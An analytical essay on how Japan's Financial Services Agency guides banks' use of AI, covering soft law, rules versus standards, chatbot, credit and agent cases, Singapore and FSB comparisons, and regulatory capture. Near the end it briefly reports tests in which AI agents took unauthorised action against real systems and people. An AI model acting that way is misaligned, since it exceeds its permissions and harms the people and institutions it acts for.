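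The case that firms follow the FSA's guidance because of its powers is not conclusive, because nobody has observed the guidance without the powers. Firms also follow advice that helps them make money or avoid embarrassment, and the powers may hardly matter for such advice, which includes much of what the FSA recommends on AI. The powers matter most when the advice is expensive to follow, the benefit goes mainly to customers or other banks, and a firm could hope that nobody would notice if it did nothing.

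A supervisor's powers are also not enough by themselves, as the securities firms showed after 1989. Firms have to believe that the supervisor will check on them and act on what it finds. If the FSA never checked whether banks had followed the May 2026 request, banks would probably take the next request less seriously.

This creates a tension with the Administrative Procedure Act. The more firms comply out of fear of the FSA's other powers, the less voluntary their cooperation is, even if no official threatens them. The FSA can reduce the tension by moving important advice into its supervisory guidelines, as it did with its advice on logins. Firms can then see what the FSA expects and comment on drafts. This is somewhat slower, but it is more honest than making a request that everyone treats as an order.

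A country that copied the FSA's surveys, forums and requests but not its powers to inspect and give orders should therefore expect weaker results. The FSA itself lacks those powers over the companies that build frontier models, because it does not license them.

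## Whether the guidance is clear enough to act on

The Discussion Paper's disclaimer makes it harder for even a willing bank to work out what the FSA wants it to do about AI. In version 1.0, the FSA writes that the paper does not express its "monitoring viewpoints or the specific actions expected" of financial firms. It keeps the disclaimer in version 1.1 and adds, in the chapter on risks, that it is not asking firms for any particular response straight away.

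The FSA has reasons for this caution. The risk of an AI system depends on its use, and the FSA calls its own analysis preliminary. Banks treated the old inspection manual as a set of rules, and they might treat a list of safeguards the same way. But a compliance officer who has to approve a new chatbot has 55 pages of the FSA's thinking and no statement of what would satisfy the FSA.

### What firms asked the FSA to clarify

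The 2024 survey included a question about what firms wanted from the FSA. The options included clearer explanations of how regulations apply to AI, a paper on uses and governance, meetings with officials, and closer alignment of AI rules between countries. Many firms chose clearer explanations. The topic they most often wanted explained was personal data, ahead of IT governance (who makes and answers for decisions about a firm's computer systems), model risk management (the checks that keep a firm from relying on faulty models) and cybersecurity.

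The Personal Information Protection Commission, not the FSA, interprets the privacy law that covers personal data, the first subject on that list. This may be why version 1.1 includes experts' views on personal data but no rulings. The FSA has much more authority over IT governance and model risk.

Firms said that older methods for managing models do not fully cover generative AI. A generative model can answer the same question differently each time, its supplier updates it often, and nobody has established a standard way to score it. According to the FSA, some firms hope that the authorities or an industry body will eventually write guidelines, but expect to manage by trial and error until then. In response, the FSA will continue its dialogue with firms about whether they control the risk properly.

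*Legal Risk Management and Governance Framework for the Use of AI* (Fukuoka and Yamamoto, 2025), a newsletter from the law firm Nishimura & Asahi, points out that no express legal requirements define AI governance, so each financial firm has to build its own. Even defining "risk" is difficult. The AI Guidelines for Business define it as the size of a harm and its likelihood, but banks usually estimate likelihood from past data, and they have little such data for generative AI.

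Firms may not want detailed rules, though. The bankers' association has objected to overly prescriptive expectations, and Fukuoka and Yamamoto warn that rigid checklists can shift attention from reducing risk to following procedure. Firms seem to want a supervisor who answers their questions without telling them how to build their systems.

### When a vague standard is the better choice

Legal scholars call this trade-off "rules versus standards". A speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour is a rule, while a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard, and a driver may learn what "reasonable" means only when a judge decides. In *Rules versus Standards* (1992), Louis Kaplow of Harvard Law School distinguishes the two by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, whereas courts or officials decide what a standard requires afterwards. A rule therefore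 takes more work to write, but a standard takes more work each time someone has to interpret it.

In a simplified form of Kaplow's argument, the rule is cheaper overall when

n × T × (s − r) > R − S

Here n is the number of firms that need to know what the law means, and T is the number of years before it goes out of date. Each firm spends s a year interpreting a standard or r interpreting a rule. R and S are the costs of writing the rule and the standard.

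Suppose a detailed rule on chatbots costs 300 million yen more to write than a general standard, and saves each bank that needs it 1 million yen a year in legal advice. The rule pays for itself in just over seven months if 500 banks need it, but takes 15 years if only 20 do. The spread of chatbots increases the number of banks that need the rule, while rapid progress in AI shortens the time before it becomes outdated.

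The calculation leaves out how firms behave when they are unsure what a standard means. In *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986), Richard Craswell and John Calfee showed that this uncertainty can lead to too much caution or too little. If a firm knows roughly what the standard requires, a little extra care greatly reduces its chance of a penalty, so it may do more than the law requires. Extra care makes less difference when the firm has almost no idea what is required, so it may do too little.

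Julia Black, a British scholar of regulation, argues in *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles-Based Regulation* (2008) that a broad principle, such as a duty to treat customers fairly, can be precise in practice if the regulator and the firms share an understanding of it. But she warns that principles meant to give firms freedom can lead them to act cautiously and alike, for instance because each does what it already knows the regulator accepts.

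Her argument is probably the best defence of the FSA on clarity. Banks that talk to officials every month may understand the guidance much better than outsiders who read only the text. The drawback is uneven treatment, since a large bank whose executive sat on the Forum's panel has heard officials discuss its concerns, while a small lender has to rely on the paper and the recordings.

Japanese firms show signs of over-caution. The FSA reports that many hesitate to use AI because of its risks or the regulations. They are still interested in it. In the 2024 survey, more than half used generative AI only internally but planned to consider it for customer services. Vague guidance explains only part of the delay, because hallucination would have made a sensible bank hesitate even under clear rules.

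Empty compliance is harder to detect. A firm could publish an AI policy that repeats the ministries' ten principles without changing its systems. Some firms wrote separate rules for generative AI and others decided that their existing rules on information were enough, and either choice could be sound. The survey covered whether firms had rules, not whether their staff followed them.

### Vague goals, methods and consequences

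A firm may not know what result it has to achieve, which steps would be enough, or what will happen if it falls short. "Use AI responsibly" is vague about the goal. "Give customers accurate information" sets a clear goal and leaves the methods open, as agile governance is meant to do. A bank cannot tell from either phrase whether one wrong answer will lead to a phone call from the FSA or a business improvement order.

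Vague consequences can also be useful, because they let a supervisor be lenient with a firm that reports an honest mistake. The FSA suggests such leniency when it promises to solve problems through dialogue. Without examples, however, a bank's board cannot judge how serious a mistake has to be before the leniency ends.

### A chatbot that misinforms a customer

Suppose a customer asks a bank's chatbot whether an investment fund guarantees their money, and the chatbot wrongly answers yes. Version 1.1 is more helpful on this problem than on most others. The bank can use the four groups of safeguards, and the FSA passes on what firms have learned about the causes of false answers. For example, if a bank's files contain many old versions of a document and only one current one, the model is more likely to repeat the old terms. Some firms have the model tell the user when a search finds nothing.

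The FSA also considers it inappropriate to demand that AI never be wrong, since people make mistakes too. In its view, the accuracy required depends on the use, the state of the technology and what society will accept. This spares banks an impossible standard, but they still cannot tell from the paper whether, for example, a chatbot that misdescribes a product in one conversation in 1,000 is accurate enough.

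Existing law is stricter. The Financial Instruments and Exchange Act bans firms from giving customers false information when selling investments, and from presenting uncertain gains as certain. Under the Consumer Contract Act, a customer who bought the fund because of a false statement about an important matter can cancel the contract, even if the bank did not mean to mislead. A third statute makes sellers liable for damages if they fail to explain the risk of loss.

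The customer is therefore fairly well protected, and the main uncertainty is how the FSA would treat the bank. That depends partly on whether the chatbot was soliciting the customer, which the FSA describes as targeting a particular user to draw them into a transaction. The FSA may later consider how strongly the AI influences investors' decisions and how closely sales staff are involved. In version 1.1, it also leaves open whether an on-screen warning reduces the bank's responsibility and how soon the bank should contact other customers who received the same wrong answer.

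### A credit model that cannot explain a refusal

Despite the disclaimer, version 1.1 comes close to setting a specific expectation for important decisions such as lending. The FSA writes that the firm itself needs to be able to check and explain that the decision was reasonable, which would be hard if, for example, a loan officer could not say why the bank's AI model gave an application a low score. Depending on the system, this may involve knowing the model's training data, the documents it consulted and the instructions it received, as well as recording and monitoring its output.

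Later in the same section, the FSA relaxes its position on explainability. It accepts that a complete explanation is extremely difficult for generative AI, and asks firms to provide information as far as necessary and technically possible, so that customers and staff find the result acceptable. A cautious bank could cite the earlier passage to reject a model that a bolder bank would keep under the later one.

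The FSA's closest example is a firm that uses a supplier's tool to show which inputs most influence its credit model. In the shop owner's case, the tool might show that a low cash balance reduced the score most. That would help the bank spot a badly built model, but the owner might still not know how to get a loan next time, because the effect of a higher balance may depend on the rest of the application.

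Existing law adds less here than in the chatbot case. Japan has no general statute that entitles rejected borrowers to specific reasons. The FSA's supervisory guidelines call for banks to have arrangements for explaining refusals to the extent possible, and supervisors can follow up on this. But a bank can explain less when its model is opaque, so it could weaken the duty by choosing such a model. The privacy law lets people request the data a firm holds about them, but it does not clearly entitle them to the reasoning behind a score.

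The FSA has not decided whether a list of influential inputs is a sufficient explanation, or whether customers should get as much detail as supervisors. It also does not explain how a bank should choose between an accurate model that it cannot explain and a slightly less accurate one that it can.

### An agent that pays or trades for a customer

Suppose a customer tells an AI agent to keep enough money in their account for bills and invest the rest. The agent overlooks a mortgage payment and buys shares, so the payment fails. The short section on agents in version 1.1 would not help the bank much, because the FSA mainly uses it to report the Forum's hopes that groups of agents could automate much of a firm's work and ease labour shortages.

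The most practical detail, from another part of the paper, is that one firm is building a single platform to list its agents, monitor their performance, manage their costs and life cycle, and control what each one is allowed to do. Controlling permissions matters most for payments, but the FSA does not discuss spending limits, when an agent should stop to ask the customer, or who bears the loss when the agent makes a mistake.

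Some existing law would apply. A company that passes customers' payment instructions to banks generally has to register under the Banking Act, and one that makes investment decisions for customers generally has to register as an investment manager. Because the law is technology-neutral, using an AI agent does not remove those duties.

Rules on compensation fit this example less well. A 2005 statute protects depositors when thieves use forged or stolen cards at cash machines. It does not cover internet banking, where fraud victims rely largely on a voluntary industry policy. Both the statute and the policy address theft, whereas the customer in this example chose the agent and gave it access to the account.

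The FSA's aim of having firms use phishing-resistant logins may also conflict with its aim of having them explore AI boldly. A bank that lets outside AI agents into accounts has to let them log in without making those accounts vulnerable to phishing again, and the FSA gives no advice on how to do this in version 1.1.

### Singapore's guidelines and the Financial Stability Board's report

Singapore has gone further than Japan in stating what it expects. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial supervisor, opened a consultation on draft guidelines for AI risk on 13 November 2025. Tan (2026) reports in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* that MAS issued the final version on 7 October 2026. The guidelines apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, including AI agents (Digital Policy Alert, *Guidelines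 on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*).

Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) lists four main expectations. Firms should oversee AI with clear accountability, manage its risks from development to retirement, manage those of AI from other companies, and do all this in proportion to the risk. The duty to manage other companies' AI is fairly definite. CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reports that firms answer for AI in their services even if another company developed or runs it. A Singapore bank therefore could not excuse the chatbot's false answer by blaming its supplier.

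The 2025 draft was more detailed than these headings suggest. It called for a firm-wide inventory of AI (MLex, 2025). Fintech News Singapore's *Proposed rules show MAS is ready to end unchecked AI growth* adds that firms would need ways to detect shifts in a model's behaviour and to switch a system off. They would also have to decide which model changes were significant enough to require new checks. This last requirement is still a standard, because each firm decides what "significant" means.

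The guidelines are soft law too. Under MAS's general policy, departing from guidelines is not an offence, but firms know in advance that their record of compliance can affect MAS's assessment of their risk.

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) is less demanding. Lai (2026) reported in *FSB releases guidance for responsible AI adoption* on 16 October 2026 that the FSB had released 12 sound practices for financial institutions. In the June consultation version, the FSB (2026) called them a "menu" that firms "could apply", and illustrated them with case studies from real firms. Hodge (2026) writes in *Financial Stability Board sets out 12 'sound practices'* that firms "should consider" the practices in the issued report.

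Orrick's *Financial Stability Board publishes report on ‘sound’ AI practices for financial institutions* (2026) lists the subjects of the June version of the Financial Stability Board's (FSB) practices, including board oversight, data, explainability, human oversight and cyber risk. These overlap heavily with the FSA's. The FSB states in *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) that its decisions are not binding. But Skadden, an American law firm, predicts in *The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026) that the practices will influence supervisors. If so, the FSA may eventually raise them with Japanese firms.

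| | Discussion Paper 1.1 | Singapore guidelines | FSB report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | A basis for dialogue | Supervisory expectations | Practices for firms to consider |
| Date by which firms should comply | None | October 2027 for oversight and risk systems, October 2028 for life-cycle controls | None |
| If a firm ignores it | No penalty, though the subject may come up in dialogue | MAS may judge the firm riskier | Nothing directly |

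Unlike a firm in Japan, a firm in Singapore knows which duties its supervisor has in mind, when they start and why they matter. The two countries differ less in their guidance on methods. Singapore is not much more precise than Japan, and the FSA's list of safeguards for chatbots includes some quite concrete suggestions.

### Whether early precision would lock in bad rules

The FSA has responded to calls for more detail by saying that AI is changing too quickly. In version 1.1, it considers it inappropriate to commit to any particular response at this stage. A detailed rule might preserve practices that were current when officials wrote it but have since become outdated.

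The chatbot case partly supports this. If version 1.0 had required employees to check a model's answers, the FSA would have had to rewrite the rule within five months to allow the avatar service. But the FSA could have required a bank that discovers a false answer to correct it and contact the affected customers within, say, five working days. That rule would have lasted, because it would work for an avatar, a chatbot or a misprinted leaflet.

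American credit law offers a longer test. Since 1976, it has entitled rejected loan applicants to the specific reasons for the decision, and this requirement has stayed in force through several generations of credit models. A lender may have to give up an accurate model that it cannot explain, but that reflects a choice about what borrowers deserve, and the rule has not gone out of date. American officials did withdraw guidance on AI in credit decisions in 2025, as the FSA mentions in version 1.1. The withdrawal followed a change of government, so it is weak evidence that detailed guidance goes out of date.

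The argument is strongest for agents, because firms have so little experience with them. MAS is also holding back, and plans to consult in 2027 on what further guidance would be useful. Meanwhile, *MAS lays groundwork for AI agents to make payments, manage funds* (Tan, 2026) reports that MAS will develop a protocol to help financial institutions establish an agent's identity, authority and mandate. A bank has to know whose agent it is dealing with and what the customer has allowed the agent to do, whichever model it runs on.

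Waiting is also riskier for agents than for chatbots, since a mistaken payment can be immediate and hard to recover. The FSA could reduce the danger of lock-in with a temporary answer. For instance, it could ask firms that offer agents to refund mistaken payments up to a fixed amount, and let the request lapse after a year unless renewed. Some firms might delay their agents as a result, and some customers might supervise theirs less carefully, but everyone would know who pays for mistaken payments.

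Singapore's timetable shows how long precise guidance can take to come into effect. The draft proposed a 12-month transition, but firms now have two years to meet the expectations on life-cycle controls. At METR's latest rate, a doubling every 3.6 months, AI time horizons would grow about a hundredfold in that time. A particular test of a model's accuracy might be outdated by then, but an expectation that a bank can switch off a faulty system should still apply.

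MAS deals with this by keeping much of the practical detail out of its guidelines. A consortium that included banks and insurers wrote a separate handbook, published in March 2026, and FinTech Global's *MAS launches AI risk handbook for financial firms* (2026) reports that it will be updated periodically. The FSA could similarly put a short statement of its expectations in its supervisory guidelines and keep the changing examples in the Discussion Paper. It can also give firms definite answers without writing new rules, as it did on sharing customer conversations with a systems subsidiary.

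## Whether industry steers the supervisor

Much of the new advice in version 1.1 came from the firms the FSA advises. This makes the advice practical, but it also lets firms influence what their supervisor considers reasonable. The fifth premise is that the FSA's judgement stays independent despite this influence.

### Three routes to capture

The danger is regulatory capture, in which supervision persistently favours the industry at the public's expense. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) helps explain why the public does not stop them. Suppose a rule saves a bank 5 billion yen a year and costs each of its 10 million customers 500 yen. The bank has good reason to send lawyers to every meeting about the rule,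 but each customer has little reason to attend.

The most familiar route to capture is material. An official goes easy on a bank in return for something of value, such as expensive dinners or the prospect of a job.

Informational capture can occur without dishonesty, because a supervisor that knows only what firms tell it will underestimate the problems they have no reason to mention.

Cultural capture happens when regulators come to share the industry's outlook. In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014), the law professor James Kwak suggests that regulators are more easily persuaded by people they identify with, look up to or meet often.

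Close contact with banks does not by itself prove capture, since supervisors need it to understand the industry. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a demanding test in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014). Anyone alleging capture should explain what the public interest required, show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest, and show that the industry's deliberate efforts plausibly caused the move. For the FSA, good evidence would be a draft asking banks to compensate customers for a chatbot's mistakes, a letter from banks objecting, and a final version without the request. A series of such cases would suggest capture, though a single one might be an ordinary compromise.

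### Who takes part

The cyber working group is the most closed of the FSA's bodies on AI. According to Okasaka, in *Japan's bank regulator sets up forum to counter Mythos-powered cyber threats*, it has 36 members, and its chair is Osamu Terai, the chief information security officer of Mizuho Financial Group. The Financial Services Agency publishes the list of members. Leaving out the FSA, which acts as secretariat, they are:

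- five banks and the company that runs the stock exchange
- 12 technology companies, including Anthropic's Japanese unit, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft's Japanese unit
- 14 industry associations and related bodies
- four public bodies, including the Bank of Japan

The list has no consumer organisation, university or independent security researcher.

The choice of chair may have an ordinary explanation. According to the FSA's magazine, Mizuho Bank's president attended the minister's meeting in April as chairman of the bankers' association, a post the largest banks take in turn. The FSA's orders to Mizuho in 2021 also suggest that it has not favoured the bank.

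Some members sell products or services that other members may want. Okasaka reported growing interest among Japanese banks in access to Mythos, which would mean buying from another member. Companies such as NTT Data and Hitachi, which run systems for banks, could earn more from the night and holiday cover recommended in the May 2026 request, though they would also have to find the engineers. The FSA needs to hear from these companies, but apart from the public bodies, no member is responsible for considering whether the advice serves customers.

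Customers had an obvious interest in at least one of the measures, planning ahead for shutdowns of services such as internet banking. A consumer representative might have asked how people would pay their rent during a shutdown and who would cover the late fees. Outsiders cannot tell whether anyone in the group asked these questions.

The Forum was much more open, with live video and published slides, but its membership was similar. The FSA's list for the first meeting, which leaves out people who only watched, has 48 organisations: 28 companies, 18 associations, the Ministry of Finance and the Bank of Japan. The FSA had planned the Forum for financial firms, AI developers, suppliers, academics, foreign authorities and ministries, but did not mention consumers. It advertised the meetings on its website and through industry associations. A consumer group could presumably have asked to join,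 but nobody was responsible for inviting one.

The November meeting dealt with AI services for customers. The FSA acknowledged that AI might give customers wrong explanations, and said it wanted to encourage firms' efforts. All six panellists came from banking, securities or insurance groups. Firms did speak up for customers to some extent. The FSA recorded one opinion from the earlier discussions that protecting customers requires strict design, continuous monitoring and more care where a customer's circumstances call for it.

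| | Forum, first meeting | Cyber working group | Canadian workshop, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 48 organisations | 36 organisations | More than 55 experts |
| Consumer organisations | None | None | Included |
| Who led it | FSA official moderated the panel | Mizuho executive | Consumer agency and a research institute |
| What the public can see | Video and slides | Member list and the resulting request | Summary report |

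The Canadian workshop is a useful comparison because it was also about AI in finance. The Global Risk Institute held it with Canada's Financial Consumer Agency and summarises it in *FIFAI II*. The workshop covered consumer protection and financial well-being, and people from consumer organisations took part alongside industry, supervisors and academics. It shows that a supervisor can find consumer representatives able to discuss AI, though not that Canada's policy is better.

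### Who sets the agenda

Industry's influence over which subjects officials discuss may matter more than its influence over what they decide. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Kevin Wei and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 17 experts on American AI policy about how industry might capture it. Agenda-setting came up in 15 interviews, direct advocacy in 13 and information management in nine. These are opinions about the United States, and the interviews did not measure how much industry had changed any policy.

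Still, the Forum was vulnerable to this kind of influence, because the FSA based the later agendas largely on concerns that industry bodies and companies had raised in June. The FSA's own draft list of issues for that first meeting included financial exclusion. People could lose access to ordinary financial services if many lenders relied on the same model and it kept rejecting the same applicants. Firms have little reason to raise this problem, since each sees only its own rejections, and it was not the main subject of any later meeting.

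The FSA held fewer meetings than it had planned, so it had to drop some topics, including financial exclusion. There is no sign that anyone asked it to drop that one, but a speaker representing rejected borrowers would probably have pressed to keep it.

### A supervisor that also promotes AI

In a single sentence, the FSA lists its duties of financial stability, consumer protection and fair markets and commits itself to helping firms "confidently pursue AI-driven innovation". Its innovation office ran the Forum and receives comments on the Discussion Paper.

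These roles can support each other. Customers gain if a chatbot answers their questions at midnight, and firms will struggle to sell AI services that people distrust. But the roles conflict when something goes wrong. If a popular chatbot misleads thousands of customers, the officials who encouraged banks to launch such services have a reason to see the problem as minor.

A similar combination failed badly in Japan's nuclear industry. Before the Fukushima accident of 2011, the nuclear safety agency was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear energy. A commission appointed by parliament concluded in 2012 that the industry had captured its regulators, partly because it knew far more than they did. Japan then created a new nuclear regulator outside that ministry.

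The FSA is better placed in some respects, because it uses detailed records of loans and share trades to analyse banks and markets itself and does not have to accept a bank's account of its lending. However, it has relied mainly on a voluntary survey, interviews and the Forum to learn how firms use AI. It has brought in academic advisers on data and AI, but acknowledges that it still has to develop staff with these skills.

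This dependence is partly a choice. The FSA could use the Banking Act to demand reports on AI failures, or examine a bank's logs during an inspection, and so learn about mistakes that executives would not describe on a public panel.

### Whom the revisions favoured

The two editions of the Discussion Paper allow a rough before-and-after test, because the Forum took place between them.

| Change in version 1.1 | Effect on firms | Effect on customers |
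|---|---|---|
| Four groups of safeguards | Examples to copy | Warnings, access to staff and follow-up, if firms adopt them |
| Conversation records for building AI | Firms need not always remove non-public information first | No direct gain, but protection against leaks still applies |
| Experts' view on training AI with personal data | Firms may not have to list training among their stated purposes | Less notice of how firms use their data |
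| Experts' view on outside AI services | Firms must supervise the provider | The provider should not train on their data without the firm's instruction |
| Investment advice from AI | No exemption from sales rules | Sales rules may still protect them |

The third row concerns the rule that Japanese firms must normally state the purposes for which they use personal information. The privacy regulator does not count turning data into statistics as a separate purpose, and the experts at the Forum thought the same reasoning could sometimes cover training a model. They also thought that a firm that goes on to use the model should consider whether customers could reasonably expect that use. This view may well be correct in law, but it reduces work for firms, and the programme had no speaker from a consumer or privacy campaign to question it.

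Some of the paper's content can be traced directly to speakers. An association for privacy technology presented in November, and the Financial Services Agency then added such technologies to version 1.1 as one possible way to protect data. The association influenced the paper, but its advice may also have been good, since techniques that let several banks train a model without pooling customer records could benefit both sides.

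The changes favoured both firms and customers. The FSA did not remove any legal protection, and it gave securities firms a helpful answer to only one of the three questions they brought. The largest addition, the safeguards, would mainly protect customers if firms used them. The commentator 安野 sees the FSA's interest widening from promoting AI to include protecting the people who use it, but he writes for an insurer's research institute, so he is not an outside critic.

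The most enthusiastic passages, including a pledge to help Japanese financial innovation lead the world, are also older than the Forum. They appeared in FSA's *AI ディスカッションペーパー（第 1.0 版）* (2025), and the FSA kept nearly all of the wording in 2026. The Forum therefore cannot have caused the favourable attitude to AI, which also matches the elected government's policy. Firms could have influenced version 1.0 through the survey and interviews, but there is no earlier draft to compare it with.

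The omissions from version 1.1 count more against the FSA. Version 1.1 includes no compensation scheme for customers and no clear standard for explaining a refused loan. A consumer group would probably have asked for both, and firms would have had to pay for them. The omissions are consistent with regulatory capture, but also with a cautious agency that had promised not to set requirements yet.

Singapore's experience suggests that a supervisor can work closely with industry without issuing soft guidance. Banks and insurers helped write the handbook that accompanies the Monetary Authority of Singapore's (MAS) guidelines, yet MAS still set expectations with dates.

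### The Finance Ministry and its retired officials

Until 1998 the Ministry of Finance supervised Japan's banks, and material capture was a problem. Large banks employed staff whose job was to befriend ministry officials and find out what they were planning. In January 1998 prosecutors arrested two of the ministry's bank inspectors for accepting lavish entertainment from banks in return for favours such as advance notice of inspections. The finance minister resigned, and the ministry later disciplined more than 100 officials.

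A separate Financial Supervisory Agency took over in June 1998 and became part of today's FSA in 2000. The scandal strengthened the case for a separate agency, but parliament had already passed the law creating it in 1997, after earlier failures in bank supervision. A 1999 ethics law led to strict limits on gifts and entertainment from companies that officials deal with.

Jobs after retirement are harder to judge. In the Japanese practice of *amakudari*, or "descent from heaven," senior officials retire into well-paid posts at companies that their ministry oversees. In *Did Amakudari Undermine the Effectiveness of Regulator Monitoring in Japan?* (2001), Akiyoshi Horiuchi and Katsutoshi Shimizu found that regional banks that took in former Finance Ministry officials tended to be less sound than others. This fits the suspicion that banks hired the officials in return for lenient supervision.

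It could also mean that weak banks were more likely to receive such officials. *Monitoring the Monitors* (2002), by Adrian van Rixtel and Wolter Hassink, gives some support for this, finding that poor results made an appointment more likely. On that reading, the authorities were sending people they trusted to watch troubled banks. Both studies cover a period before the current rules. Since the end of 2008, ministries have not been allowed to arrange such jobs, and former officials face a two-year limit on lobbying their old offices.

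Research from other countries is also mixed. Ernesto Dal Bó's *Regulatory Capture: A Review* (2006) explains why the prospect of an industry job has an uncertain effect on supervision. An official who hopes to work for a bank may avoid offending it, or may supervise it strictly to show skills that banks will pay for.

There is no public evidence that gifts or job offers influenced the FSA's work on AI, but some overlap between public and private posts remains. The head of the Japan AI Safety Institute, which now belongs to the working group, was also an insurance executive when the Forum last met. Such appointments bring in scarce expertise, but they also make it more important to disclose who has an interest in what.

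### Secrecy, competition and lobbying

The FSA says it keeps the working group's discussions private because they involve cybersecurity information. This is a good reason to keep the details secret. A record of which banks had unpatched systems would help criminals, and firms would stop admitting weaknesses if they expected the news to report them.

The risk of helping attackers is a weaker reason for publishing no account of the working group at all. The FSA publishes the main points it raises in meetings with banking associations. It could do something similar for the working group after six months without helping attackers, listing the subjects discussed, the measures members rejected and any commercial interests they declared.

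The May request is some evidence that banks did not control the group, since they would have been unlikely to ask for such a costly list of measures. But the FSA did not ask banks to report publicly on what they had done, and a reluctant bank might care more about avoiding that than about getting a shorter list.

Competition between members is another safeguard. OpenAI and Google would object if the FSA recommended Anthropic's model, and banks have good reason to resist advice that mainly benefits their suppliers. But rivals do not check one another where their interests agree. Banks would all prefer not to pay fixed compensation for an AI system's mistakes, just as suppliers would all prefer to limit their liability.

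Defenders of dialogue can also point out that companies lobby lawmakers, as they did over the European Union's AI Act. Legislation is also open to capture, and a bad statute is harder to correct than a bad discussion paper. One difference is how much the agency must disclose. When a Japanese agency makes a regulation, the Administrative Procedure Act normally requires it to publish a draft, invite comments and publish its response to them. This requirement does not cover the Discussion Paper. The FSA invites comments on it by email, but has no legal duty to disclose who commented or what it did with their suggestions.

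On this evidence, the FSA is exposed to capture, but nobody has shown that industry has captured it. The FSA is most exposed through information, because firms supply most of what it knows about their use of AI. Cultural capture is also possible, since officials share the industry's enthusiasm and meet the same executives repeatedly, though their enthusiasm may simply follow government policy. The published record contains no case in which the FSA gave up a customer protection because firms wanted it to. For the working group, this is only mildly reassuring, because outsiders would not see such a case if it happened.

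### Giving the public a seat

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite argued in *Responsive Regulation* (1992) that regulators and firms learn to cooperate when they meet repeatedly and have room to make deals, but that these conditions also make capture easier. Ending the dialogue would remove the danger but also the benefits, so they proposed adding a third party, which they called tripartism.

Under tripartism, a public-interest group gets the same information as the regulator, a seat in negotiations between the regulator and firms, and the same legal standing as the regulator to take a firm to court. A group with only a seat might not understand the discussion. If it also had the information but no legal standing, it could object, but the regulator and firms could ignore it.

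The Forum would be the easiest place to start. The FSA could put a consumer organisation on each panel, let it propose one subject for the agenda, and give it anonymous data on complaints and AI failures. Financial exclusion might then have had its own meeting. There is a precedent in financial education, where Japan's Committee for the Promotion of Financial Education lists a representative of Foster Forum, a citizens' group concerned with the quality of financial products, among its members, alongside industry bodies and FSA officials.

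The working group needs a different arrangement, because a consumer group would have little to add on how to install patches and each extra member increases the risk of a leak. The FSA could appoint an independent security researcher who has no contracts with the other members and is bound by the same duty of confidentiality. It could consult a consumer organisation separately on measures that directly affect the public, such as shutdowns.

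Japan already grants some of this legal standing. Since 2007, certified consumer organisations have been able to ask courts to stop certain unfair contract terms and sales practices, and since 2016 a smaller number have also been able to seek compensation for groups of consumers. If a bank's chatbot repeatedly made false claims about a fund, such an organisation might be able to act. It could not enforce the May request or the safeguards in version 1.1, because these do not bind banks.

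Tripartism has weaknesses too. Consumer organisations have small budgets and few AI specialists, so a seat may achieve little unless the government pays for expert help. Firms could also capture the group, for example by funding it, or the group could pursue a cause that most customers do not share. To address these risks, Ayres and Braithwaite proposed letting other groups compete for the role. The FSA could appoint a consumer organisation for two years, publish the objections it raises, and then invite others to apply.

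## Whether dialogue reaches the companies that build frontier models

The sixth premise is that dialogue reaches those whose choices create the risk. Many AI risks come from choices made by a few companies, mostly American and Chinese, that don't need a licence from the FSA. For example, a consumer organisation on the Forum's panel could ask a bank why its chatbot gave a wrong answer, and the bank might not know because another company trained the model.

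### From the developer to the customer

Mitsubishi UFJ (MUFG) is a good example of how banks get their AI. On 2 December 2026, Amazon's cloud business in Japan announced that MUFG had chosen it as one of its main AI providers. According to FinWave Japan's *MUFG、AWSと生成AI活用を加速、全従業員が使いこなす「AIネイティブ企業」へ* (2026), MUFG's bank already uses Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, through Amazon's Bedrock service. The bank also plans to move its contact centres, with about 2,500 seats, to an Amazon system and is considering AI to help staff during calls. If Claude writes part of the software behind a savings account, the saver depends on Anthropic, Amazon and the bank, but has a contract only with the bank.

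| Link in the chain | Example | What it decides | The FSA's authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Anthropic | Training, safety tests, release, who gets access | No licence; the FSA can ask for cooperation |
| Cloud or software supplier | Amazon | Hosting, security settings, which models it offers | Limited, where the supplier does work for a bank |
| Bank | MUFG | Uses, permissions, human checks | Licence, inspections and orders |
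| Customer | A saver | Whether to use the service | None; the FSA protects customers through rules on banks |

Under the Banking Act, the FSA can demand reports from a bank's contractors and subcontractors, and inspect them, if it considers this particularly necessary. These companies can refuse if they have a legitimate reason. The power probably covers a cloud company that runs a bank's systems. It is less certain to cover a developer that sells the same model to everyone, since the developer may not be doing any of the bank's work. Even if it does, the FSA could not use it to make a developer retrain a model or postpone its release.

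Some developers also deal with financial firms more directly. クラウド Watch's *NECとAnthropic、金融機関8社が連携してAIを活用した新たな価値創出に向けた取り組みを開始* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the Japanese technology company NEC began working with eight financial firms on new uses of AI in June 2026. The firms include Sumitomo Mitsui Financial Group, Daiwa and the insurer Meiji Yasuda. They can use this work to question the developer, but the developer still decides how to train the model.

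### What a bank cannot fix

A model acquires its abilities in training, and every product built on it inherits them. Schwab and colleagues add that nobody can see all of them from a single application. In July 2026, for example, the UK AI Security Institute and two frontier developers reported that AI agents had taken unauthorised action against real systems and people during tests. The institute counted 19 such events in ten test runs. A bank that tested the same model with questions about mortgages would be unlikely to discover this behaviour.

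Rare faults are hard to find even in ordinary use. Suppose a model gives a seriously wrong answer once in every 10,000 conversations. A bank that tested 1,000 conversations would have only about a 10% chance of seeing the fault (1 − 0.9999^1000 ≈ 0.095). It would need about 30,000 tests for a 95% chance, and it would have to start again whenever the developer updated the model. If customers had 2 million conversations a year with the chatbot, about 200 of them would get a seriously wrong answer.

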